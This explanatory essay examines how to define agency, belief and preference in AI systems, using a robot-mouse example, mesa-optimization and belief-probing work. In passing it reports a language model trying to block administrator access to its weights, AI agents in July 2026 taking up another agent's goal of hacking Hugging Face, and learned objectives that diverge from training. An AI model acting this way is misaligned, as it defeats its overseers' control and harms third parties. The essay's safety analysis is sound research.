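# Defining agency, belief and preference for AI systems: structural, subjective and performance-based criteria

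## What is being defined, and why it matters for safety

People use the concepts of agency, belief and preference to explain one another's behavior. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now explain machines in the same terms, but they disagree about which facts make such an explanation true. Some look at the system itself, that is, its code, its numerical weights and the training that produced them. Others look at what an observer expects of the system, and still others at what the system achieves.

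### Agents, beliefs and preferences

In a very broad sense, anything that has effects is an agent, such as an acid acting on a metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* focuses on a narrower sense, in which an agent acts intentionally and for reasons. According to the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. Philosophers disagree about when to attribute such states. Instrumentalists hold that attributing them is appropriate when it yields successful predictions. Realists also require the agent to have internal states with the right content.

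In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines a machine's belief as a representation of what things are like, and its desire as a representation of a target state to achieve or a ranking of such states. A preference is a desire of the ranking kind, which puts one outcome above another. None of this requires a humanlike inner life. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out that a robot may cross a room and do complex, goal-directed things there without beliefs that resemble a person's.

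### The formal picture

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics. A run is one execution of a system in an environment, from first input to last output. At step $t$ of a run, the world is in some state $z_t$ that the system cannot observe directly. The system receives an observation $x_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. Its history $h_t$ is everything it has received and done so far, and its policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every history.

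Beliefs enter as probabilities. The system's world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the results of actions, has two parts: $p(x \mid z)$, how likely each observation is in each state, and $T(z \mid z', a)$, how actions move the world from one state to another. The belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over the hidden states. To update it, the system first carries its old belief forward through $T$, then reweights each state by how well that state predicted the new observation:

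$$\bar q_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z'), \qquad q_t(z) \propto p(x_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z).$$

Preferences enter as a utility function $u$, a numerical ranking of outcomes, here of whole courses of events $\tau$. The ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility,

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)],$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the distribution over courses of events that the world model predicts under $\pi$. The expectation runs over the model and not over the world, so an agent can reason without a slip and still come to grief because its model is false.

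Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, it ranks lotteries as if it were computing the expectation of some utility function $u$, which is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences contain no cycles, small changes in probability never flip a preference abruptly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the preference between them. The theorem doesn't require that a utility function exist anywhere inside the agent.

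Even the distinction between belief and preference is partly a matter of notation. In active inference, a neuroscience theory that Levine presents alongside the utility picture, the goal is a probability distribution $g$ over observations, and the agent acts to bring about observations that are probable under $g$. Setting $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$ expresses this goal as a utility function, though active inference adds a separate value for gaining information.

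No real system carries out the ideal procedure. The early 2024 talk *What "structure" is and why it matters* explains that the procedure would have to weigh every possible action in every possible world. Researchers disagree about what follows from this. The forum post *We are confused about agency* defends expected utility as a good account of ideal agents and doubts that there will ever be as clean a theory of agents with limited computing power. One commenter replies that the anomalies in the present account suggest a better one remains to be found.

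### A mouse at a junction

Picture a robot mouse at a junction of two corridors. One corridor holds cheese, the left and the right equally often, and a light marks the cheese side correctly 90% of the time. (The setting is a relative of one in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), *Discovering Agents*, where a mouse on ice slips the wrong way one time in four.)

Program A consists of two lines: light left, go left; light right, go right. Program B stores a map of the junction, the number 0.9 for the reliability of the light, and a value of 1 for cheese and 0 for an empty corridor. When the light shows left, B computes the worth of each turn:

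$$\text{left: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad \text{right: } 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1,$$

and goes left. So does A. The two programs make the same move for every input, which is to say that they have the same policy, and both find the cheese in 90% of runs.

Suppose a variant of B stores 0.99 instead of 0.9. It compares 0.99 with 0.01 and turns the same way, so its behavior at this junction does not reveal that it overestimates the light's reliability. With reliability $r$ and a positive value $v$ for cheese, following the light is better whenever $rv > (1-r)v$, that is, whenever $r$ exceeds one half. An observer therefore cannot tell from the mouse's turns at this junction which number above one half it stores.

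A and B differ as a function differs from an algorithm that computes it. *Behavior versus structure*, a reference page on agent research, compares $x + x$ with $2x$, and quicksort with bubblesort. Each pair produces the same outputs through different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it.

### What safety research wants from the definitions

The most pressing use of these definitions is to find a harmful goal before a system acts on it. Capability tests may not reveal such a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with an objective its developers never intended may still look competent and helpful, because helpful behaviour serves that objective too. This argument is about what could happen, and the same paper calls the evidence of deliberate scheming limited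 and often anecdotal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights, a goal that researchers would want to detect. Many researchers worry most about learned optimizers, which are trained systems that search over options using an internally represented objective.

Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. Investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Such transcripts exist only once a run is under way, and newer models can increasingly reason without producing them. Detecting such a goal before a run would require a definition that applies to a system that isn't running.

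A system with a friendly goal can still do harm if its beliefs are false, so researchers also want to learn what it takes to be true. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination sets the pizza down in traffic. The mouse can make a similar mistake. Suppose an engineer adds a third corridor with a smaller piece of cheese that is always there, worth 0.95, and enters it on the map. Program B now takes the smaller piece, since 0.95 is more than 0.9. The variant still follows the light, since its stored 0.99 is more than 0.95, and does worse on average. An inspector who knew that stored number could have predicted the mistake from the old junction, where nothing had yet gone wrong.

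List reviews the objection that a language model's answers about what it believes need not reflect any stable belief, because they may change from one prompt to the next. He also cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann that beliefs about the world may well help a system predict text, so training could produce them, and whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. That seems right, but experimenters must decide what would count as a belief before they can test for one.

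People must also decide whether to rely on a system's choices when they cannot check every step. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination but not the turns, and the car has no time to consult anyone before it brakes, so the passenger needs grounds to trust both what the car is aiming for and how it represents the road. *We are confused about agency* lists two open problems about trust, which it credits to the researcher Abram Demski: whether people can trust what an AI system communicates, and whether the system trusts people enough to let them correct it. People can also rely on a system without attributing a mind to it. They rely on calculators without attributing goals to them, and they could rely on program A at this junction in the same way.

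### Three kinds of definition

Published definitions of an agent refer to different kinds of facts. A structural definition refers only to facts fixed before a run: code, weights, architecture or training history. Chai and Railton lean toward a structural definition, reserving "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes agency possible. They break agency into seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust collects has several of these capacities to a modest degree.

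A subjective definition refers to the beliefs of an observer, the person or system that decides whether to treat something as an agent. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it. The phrase "can be viewed" implies an observer. The best-known source of this approach is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

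A performance-based definition is based on the outcomes a system brings about, in actual or hypothetical runs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts a chess program as an agent, whether or not it "wants" to win, because it reliably reaches checkmate whatever the opponent does.

Other writers use only two kinds of definition. *AGI safety from first principles* contrasts "cognitive" definitions with "behavioural" ones, and Rajcic and Søgaard distinguish mechanistic approaches from behavioural ones. "Behavioural" then covers both what an observer expects and what actually happens, which can differ. For example, an observer may expect a mouse to find the cheese, but the mouse may fail because the light misleads it.

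Three contrasts cross here, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Fact | Before or after a run | Inside or outside the system | Depends on an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights (B's stored 0.9) | before | inside | no |
| Training history | before | outside | no |
| An observer's forecast | before | outside | yes |
| Internal activity recorded in a run | after | inside | no |
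| Outcome of a run (cheese or none) | after | outside | no |

Training history is hard to classify. It is over before the run starts, so a structural definition may use it, but inspecting the finished system may not reveal it. Including it can change whether a system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Likewise, a trained network whose policy no longer changes generally does not adapt in this way, although the training process does.

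The observer's forecast is available as early as the code, but it depends on what the observer knows, so two observers can make different forecasts about the same machine without either being mistaken.

A definition also differs from a test. List argues that successfully explaining a system in terms of beliefs and desires indicates that it is an agent, but that agency does not consist in being explainable this way, just as a driving licence indicates an ability to drive but is not that ability. A researcher can therefore define agency structurally and still gather all her evidence from behaviour.

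The mouse meets a structural definition if its program contains a map, a probability and a value, and computes the turn from them. If the definition admits history, the answer also depends on how the program came to be, and on whether its programmer would have written different code if the light had marked the wrong side. Under a subjective definition, the answer depends on what a particular observer expects. An observer who knows only about the light and the cheese may predict the turns best by assuming that the mouse is after cheese, while one who has read program A doesn't need that assumption. Under a performance-based definition, the answer depends on how often the mouse gets the cheese relative to a baseline distribution of outcomes. A mouse that turned at random would succeed in 50% of runs, against 90% for A, B and the variant. If hypothetical runs count as well, the answer also depends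 on how each program would do at other junctions, which someone has to choose.

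## Defining agents by what they contain before they run

A developer has to decide whether to keep training a system, and whether to release it, before anyone has seen what it will do in use. The developer can only forecast those outcomes when making the decision. Structural definitions refer to the system's code, weights, architecture and training history, which already exist by then.

Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, worried that programmers might build optimizing programs without realizing it. He imagined an engineer using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program so that it earns more of a numerical reward, to produce a controller. Unknown to the engineer, the controller picks its actions by their score on some other measure, which has so far risen and fallen with the reward. After release, the two may stop rising and falling together. Filan wanted a definition that someone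 could check against the source code, because one purpose of defining such systems is to avoid running them.

Knowing a system's structure also helps explain why a description fits it, and therefore when the description will stop fitting. Of the two programs that steer the robot mouse, A follows the light by a fixed rule, and B works out the same turns from its map and stored numbers. "The mouse is after cheese" predicts the turns of both equally well. If an engineer rewires the light so that it marks the wrong side nine times in ten, and enters the new reliability, 0.1, on B's map, the programs behave differently. When the light shows left, B computes 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, so it goes right and still finds the cheese in 90% of runs, while A goes left and finds it in 10%. Nobody could have foreseen this difference from the earlier turns, but someone who had read the programs would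 have known that the description would fail for A as soon as the light changed, and for B only if nobody updated the map.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known structural definition. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

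Each clause excludes something. There has to be a space $X$ of candidates, which may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. The system has to search that space for candidates that do well. The search has to happen inside the system, so a search by its designer doesn't count. And the function $O$ that scores the candidates has to be explicitly represented there too. In symbols, the system computes something close to

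$$\arg\max_{x \in X} O(x),$$

with both $X$ and $O$ among its own contents. "Close to", because a search may stop at a good candidate without finding the best one.

For program B, $X$ contains left and right, $O$ assigns them scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and B picks the option with the higher score. Program A computes nothing about the turn it doesn't take and contains no scores. The two programs have the same policy, so we can't distinguish them by their policy alone. Hubinger and colleagues accept that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it implements, not on its input-output behavior.

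Their main example, a bottle cap, comes from Filan. He recalls in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that he used it to argue against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal whenever the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets such a definition because the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer did all the searching.

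Adding a simplicity test to the definition could rule out the cap, which is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to rule out this way because it is a complicated organ. Without it he would be dead and have no income, so his bank balance is far higher than it would otherwise be. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would make him much richer, yet it isn't optimizing his bank balance.

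The test also fails in the other direction, as Frankfurt-style cases show. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who seem responsible for an act even though a hidden backup would have brought it about anyway. In a version for the mouse, a spare mouse fetches the cheese whenever B is missing. The cheese is then fetched with or without B, so B fails the test even though it still compares the two turns as before.

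Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, what its designer or training process selected it for, from its goal, what it selects its own outputs for. The bottle cap and program A have a purpose but no goal. *Optimisation*, a forum post, makes nearly the same distinction between behavior selected for its outcome, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, and behavior guided by predictions. It adds that the two often mix, and that everything that optimizes by prediction arose from some process of selection. So B has both a purpose and a goal, and the two could differ.

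The definition also gives a developer something to estimate from the training setup alone, namely whether training will tend to produce an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still under consideration. Training applies $P$ bits in total. The system will meet $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a system that can apply $x$ bits of search for itself costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training has to spread what is left over all $N$ situations, whereas the system can spend its whole $x$ on the situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

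$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and as long as the budget allows, the best $x$ is where $f'(x) = N$. To put numbers on it, let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation the best $x$ is 1, with ten it is 5, and with twenty it is 10, at which point the entire training budget goes into building the search. More varied surroundings favor systems that search for themselves. The junction offers only two situations, light left and light right, so training has little reason to produce B when A does as well.

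Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable assumptions. They also expect a preference for short programs to favor search, since a general maze-solver can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. They expect a penalty on computing time to work against search. A developer can't use any of this to determine whether a particular network searches, but it does connect the definition to things she controls.

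The definition's weak points are the words "search" and "explicitly represented". B compares two numbers, which may not count as a search. Similarly, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In the comments on the paper's forum version, one of its authors suggested that this might be rudimentary optimization, but admitted to being confused about it. The paper acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one.

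### Whether Dennett's view would do as well

The DQN came up because a commenter, appealing to Dennett's intentional stance, doubted that it matters whether a system runs a search or merely behaves as if it did. A tree behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight on its leaves, and this description gives real predictions whether the computing happened in the tree or in the evolution that produced it. A trained DQN likewise behaves as if it were seeking a high score.

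The commenter also denied that an internal objective is the better guide to behavior in unfamiliar surroundings. A DQN will keep pursuing reward wherever its estimates remain accurate, but a planner with an explicit objective will choose poor actions wherever its learned model of the world is wrong, so someone who knows the objective may still mispredict what the planner does.

The author replied, with some hesitation, that describing almost anything as an agent is a leaky abstraction, because the description breaks down somewhere, and that a good definition should keep those breakdowns small. If a system acts on an internal evaluation of X, one should expect it to fail where that evaluation doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system. The planner with a bad model fails in this way, so the structural view predicts its failure. Someone who knows only that a system looks as if it optimizes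 X doesn't know what makes it look that way, and so can't predict when it will stop looking that way.

This addresses the commenter's point about the planner. The rewired light supports the author's reply in the mouse's case, but only for an observer who can read the program. The author also granted that most of the paper's concerns apply to objectives inferred from behavior. The commenter granted that where the computation happens does matter for consciousness and some self-reflective skills.

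### Broader accounts of what agents contain

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo arrives at a structural definition, which he calls "cognitive", by rejecting two alternatives. He objects that practically any behavior maximizes some utility function, so people can predict little about a powerful AI from knowing that it is a utility maximizer. The intentional stance does allow predictions, but only by someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have, and nobody knows this about a network with a trillion parameters. Neither approach allows for bounded rationality, where a system tries to reach a goal without taking the best actions for it. Ngo concludes that researchers have to study how such a system thinks to find its goal.

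He considers the definition by Hubinger and colleagues a promising start. But he asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and he points out that the definition puts human planners in the same class as gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by small adjustments. His own account lists six abilities, each a matter of degree: awareness of being part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to distant and long-term effects, internal unity, and flexibility when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator that routes drivers around traffic judges plans by their outcomes to a limited extent. Program A belongs near the calculator, and Program B belongs near the navigator because it weighs outcomes, though only one turn ahead.

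The research group Dovetail defines agents by their components instead of their abilities. Its page *Agent* lists five parts, which the two mice have as follows.

| Part | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the environment | the mouse's body | the mouse's body |
| Input and output channels | light sensor, wheels | light sensor, wheels |
| World model | none | map and stored 0.9 |
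| Representation of values | none | 1 for cheese, 0 for no cheese |
| Mechanism that chooses by model and values | none, only a fixed rule | comparison of the two turns |

Dovetail argues for these parts by considering the kind of system it fears, one that would push the world strongly in some direction from almost any starting environment. Such a system needs some way to affect its environment and some way to learn about it. Because actions that help in one environment will do harm in another, a system that succeeds reliably must use its inputs to work out which environment it is in. Dovetail concludes that the system must have some kind of model.

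The last step is the doubtful one. Going left helps when the cheese is on the left and hurts when it is on the right, and program A tells these cases apart using only a light sensor. The step becomes more plausible as the number of environments grows, because a separate rule for each soon becomes unmanageable. How much more plausible depends on what behavior implies, which needs separate treatment. Dovetail allows that a world model may be mixed up with the planning, and that systems may have agent structure to different degrees, depending on how far they are from an ideal agent.

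### The charge of circularity

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, criticize most definitions of agency for starting from a capacity for certain kinds of behavior. They call this a circular problem, because if people infer agency only from behavior, behavior becomes the mark of agency and a mimic will pass for an agent. They also point out that performance can mislead about capacity, as when the best poker player at the table loses to a lucky hand. They reject definitions that depend on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system.

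Defining agency by behavior is circular only if the concept is meant to explain that behavior. Someone who says that a program acted as it did because it is an agent, and that it is an agent because it acted that way, has explained nothing. But a researcher who uses "agent" only as a name for a pattern of behavior avoids the circle, and can reply that a perfect mimic of agency is an agent.

Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information. A Class I system passes its input through, scaled or shifted but otherwise unchanged. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule, which may draw on memory. In a Class III system the rule itself changes with the system's activity:

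$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response, $\varepsilon_t$ noise, $\mathcal{T}_t$ the current rule, and $\mathcal{G}$ the way the rule changes. They present Class III membership as necessary but not sufficient for agency. The Class III system they simulate is an electrical component that adjusts its own sensitivity, and they don't claim it is an agent.

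Program A, which maps the side of the light to the direction of the turn, belongs in Class I. Program B calculates more, but it applies the same rule in every run, so it can't be higher than Class II. It therefore fails a condition that Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency, although it has all five of Dovetail's parts. A mouse that revised its stored value of 0.9 after every run would have a stronger claim to agency.

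The boundary between the classes is less objective than Kagan and colleagues need it to be. If one counts $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, the two equations describe a single fixed rule that takes an input and a memory and returns a response and a new memory. Whether the rule changes, or only the memory, therefore depends on what the analyst calls the rule. Their own examples illustrate the problem. They put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches fully on or off, in Class II.

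### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what conditions a state inside a language model must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model for practical reasons. Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect all of its weights, and they can record and alter its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They usually use a probe, a separate program that estimates from the activations alone whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

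A model's activations exist only during a run, but its weights determine how it would encode any sentence and how it would use that encoding. A definition based on activations is therefore still structural, and researchers can gather evidence about whether a model meets it from test runs before release.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise the beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained for accuracy failed on sentences containing "not".

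*Coherence* means that the beliefs are consistent with each other. A model that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of $p$ should give its negation $1 - p$, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its probability. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, they can check that the probabilities a model gives to the number of stars in the Milky Way being odd and being even add up to 1. But many things besides belief are coherent, such as the set of sentences that are true in some imaginary world.

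*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not use a probe that works on known facts to learn what a model believes about anything else.

A model *uses* a state if it draws on it, as one draws on a belief, to decide what to output. Researchers can test this by changing the state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends taking an umbrella into the rain. A researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, its original advice relied on that state. The test is harder to apply in general because nobody has a good overall picture of how a language model arrives at its output, and because true beliefs are useful to both honest speakers and liars, who say different things.

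Program B's stored 0.9 does well on these conditions. It is accurate, because it matches the light's real reliability, and coherent, because B assigns the other corridor 0.1. Uniformity means little for a program with one subject. B also uses the number, since changing it to 0.2 makes B turn away from the light. Changing it to 0.99 doesn't change what B does at this junction, so an intervention can have no effect even when the state is in use. The variant that stores 0.99 has a somewhat less accurate belief but uses it just as much.

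Program A has no state to which one could apply the conditions separately. To make the mouse avoid cheese in B, an engineer changes the value of cheese from 1 to $-1$ and leaves the 0.9 alone, and B turns away from the light. In A she has to rewrite the rules, because A doesn't store what it takes to be true separately from what it pursues.

Uniformity fits poorly in a structural definition because it refers in part to the observer, while the other three conditions refer to the model and the world. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to the people who study it, and they say that what satisfies it depends on the available techniques. The same weights could therefore fail the condition today and meet it after someone invents a better probe. A strict structuralist would have to treat uniformity as a condition on measuring beliefs,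 not on having them.

### Meaning as what a state was selected to track

The four conditions don't determine what a state is about. B's 0.9 could represent the light's reliability, or the battery's charge if that happens to be 90%. Teleosemantics appeals to the state's history to settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the content of a mental representation depends at least in part on functions, in the sense that the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. Proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On this view, a state represents what it was selected to track.

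This view has the advantage of allowing for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, if a training process adjusted B's number to match the light, then the number is about the light, and the variant's 0.99 is a false belief about the light. If a state instead meant whatever it correlated with, it could hardly be wrong, because a failure of correlation would just change its meaning. Thoughts about things that don't exist are a related difficulty for any theory of content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Billy can love Santa although there is no Santa for his thoughts to be connected with.

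Program A may also fare better under teleosemantics than under the four conditions. If the programmer kept the rule because the light goes with the cheese, the state of A's sensor has the function of tracking the cheese, and a misleading light makes that state misrepresent where the cheese is.

Suppose two weight files are identical bit for bit, but one was produced by training over thousands of runs at the junction and the other by a random number generator, by chance. With either file installed, the mouse computes the same numbers and makes the same turns, and both files meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions equally well. On the historical theory, only the trained file contains a belief about the light, because nothing selected the number in the other file to track anything.

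Philosophers know this problem from Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski replies that his version of teleosemantics can ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts because they are still "well-understood as being optimized" to match the world, much as the wish to win explains a grandmaster's moves. A critic objects that this gives up the theory, because if a useful description is enough, a thought's history no longer constitutes its content and Demski has moved to the intentional stance.

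The critic seems right about what the reply implies. An engineer can ignore the coincidence, since even a thousand-bit file generated at random would match a given one with probability $2^{-1000}$. Real duplicates are copies, and a copy of a trained file exists because of what training did to the original, so a teleosemanticist can say that it inherits the history. That history can help determine what a number in the file represents. But once the weights and the environment are known, it adds nothing to a prediction of what the mouse will do, so someone who needs that prediction has no reason to treat the two files differently.

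### Objectives inside the system and objectives inferred from it

Preferences can also be defined by a system's contents or by its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the one training uses to select the system. The mesa-objective is the one a learned optimizer uses to choose its outputs. The behavioral objective is the one a system appears to pursue, or more exactly the one that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior.

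Every system, even a brick, has a behavioral objective, because one can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The system maximizes that function perfectly. For the bottle cap, this objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which isn't useful. A commenter also objected that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning isn't well defined, because the term leaves open whether to assume that the system chooses optimally and how to decide between two reward functions that fit equally well.

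The difference matters most when two objectives agree throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, and another function gives 1 for reaching something red. Both give the same score in training, so an agent that pursues red things gets the maximum score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the red objects as competently as it once headed for the doors. If it is an optimizer, its mesa-objective already differed from the base objective at the end of training.

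Programs A and B have the same behavioral objective at the junction because they make the same turns. Only B also contains an objective, the value of 1 for cheese, which it multiplies by its probabilities to get its scores. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-objective to be in active use, so a number in the code that is merely labelled "value" doesn't qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein require the same of beliefs.

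An observer can also infer the wrong objective for a system that has a real one. The third corridor always holds a smaller piece of cheese worth 0.95, and the variant that stores the light's reliability as 0.99 follows the light. An observer who knows that the light is right 90% of the time, and who assumes that the mouse chooses well, will conclude that $0.9v > 0.95$, and so that the mouse values the larger piece at more than 1.05. In fact it values the larger piece at 1 and overestimates the light. The right repair depends on which explanation is true. Correcting the stored reliability to 0.9 makes the variant take the smaller piece, but a mouse that valued the larger piece at 1.1 would still follow the light, since $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. The example illustrates Ngo's point about bounded rationality.

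### Dangerous systems that don't search

Several researchers have objected that the definition of an optimizer is too narrow for its purpose. The commenter who defended Dennett's view said that people may need to worry even more about apparent objectives than about internal ones, because apparent ones can arise in systems that run no search. A reviewer of the paper doubted that neural networks, or human minds, have anything like an explicit search algorithm at their core. If that is right, a definition that requires one could miss the systems that people most need to find. Ngo gives an example of harm without a goal: an AI that trades on the stock market so well that it accumulates great power, without understanding its effect on society. In a real case, agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage they did doesn't depend on whether their weights implement a search.

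Hubinger and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write in a footnote that their ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. One can also defend the definition as a deliberate restriction. They never offered it as a definition of danger, and a narrow class is easier to reason about. The arguments about varied environments and red doors depend on knowing what kind of algorithm is running.

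This is a good defense of the definition as a starting point for theory, but not as a safety check. A developer who finds no search in a system can't infer that it is safe, because harmful systems may not use search and inspecting the weights may not reveal a search that is there. This objection doesn't apply to structural definitions in general. Ngo's list of abilities and Dovetail's five parts are also structural, and neither requires search to be the mechanism.

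If the definition is widened to include anything that reliably steers the world toward some outcome, the bottle cap counts as an agent again. Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids this, since the cap then scores near zero and a large network of learned rules may get a substantial score. But this approach needs a way to measure the distance from an ideal agent, and a standard for how short a distance should cause concern. Dovetail says that such degrees should be definable, but doesn't specify the measure.

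## Defining agents by what an observer expects of them

People treat one another as agents because it helps them predict what others will do, and they do so without inspecting anyone's brain. Subjective definitions base agency on this practice, so an observer can apply them even to a neural network whose weights nobody knows how to interpret.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will do what its designer built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices.

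Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well even without searching ahead, so it may not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" fits on one line.

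The choice of stance depends on the observer, but it isn't arbitrary. Dennett calls a pattern in data "real" if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose the robot mouse makes 1,000 turns, following a light that marks the cheese correctly 90% of the time. Listing the turns one by one takes 1,000 bits. An observer who knows where the cheese was can write "it went for the cheese" and then encode only the exceptions, which takes about 469 bits. Assuming that the mouse is after cheese thus shortens the record by more than half, and that saving is a fact about the turns. The descriptions available to her depend on what else she knows. If she also has a record of the light, she can write "it followed the light" and needs no exceptions.

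### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. Their observer is an artificial reasoner that watches a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and compares two hypotheses. If the system is a device, a rule $d$ leads directly from inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it has a utility function $u$ and mostly takes the actions that are best by $u$. The observer doesn't know which rule or which utility function, so it averages over many of each, with weights $w$:

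$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

The two hypotheses start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The agents in $\pi_u$ are allowed mistakes. Each takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$, and the observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. Where there are two actions and only one is best, an agent that picks the best one in $k$ of $T$ steps gets

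$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

For a device with two actions, each situation it can distinguish contributes a factor of $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of times it took each action in that situation.

Suppose the mouse runs ten times and follows the light every time. The light shows left in five runs and right in five, and it is wrong once, so the mouse finds the cheese in nine runs.

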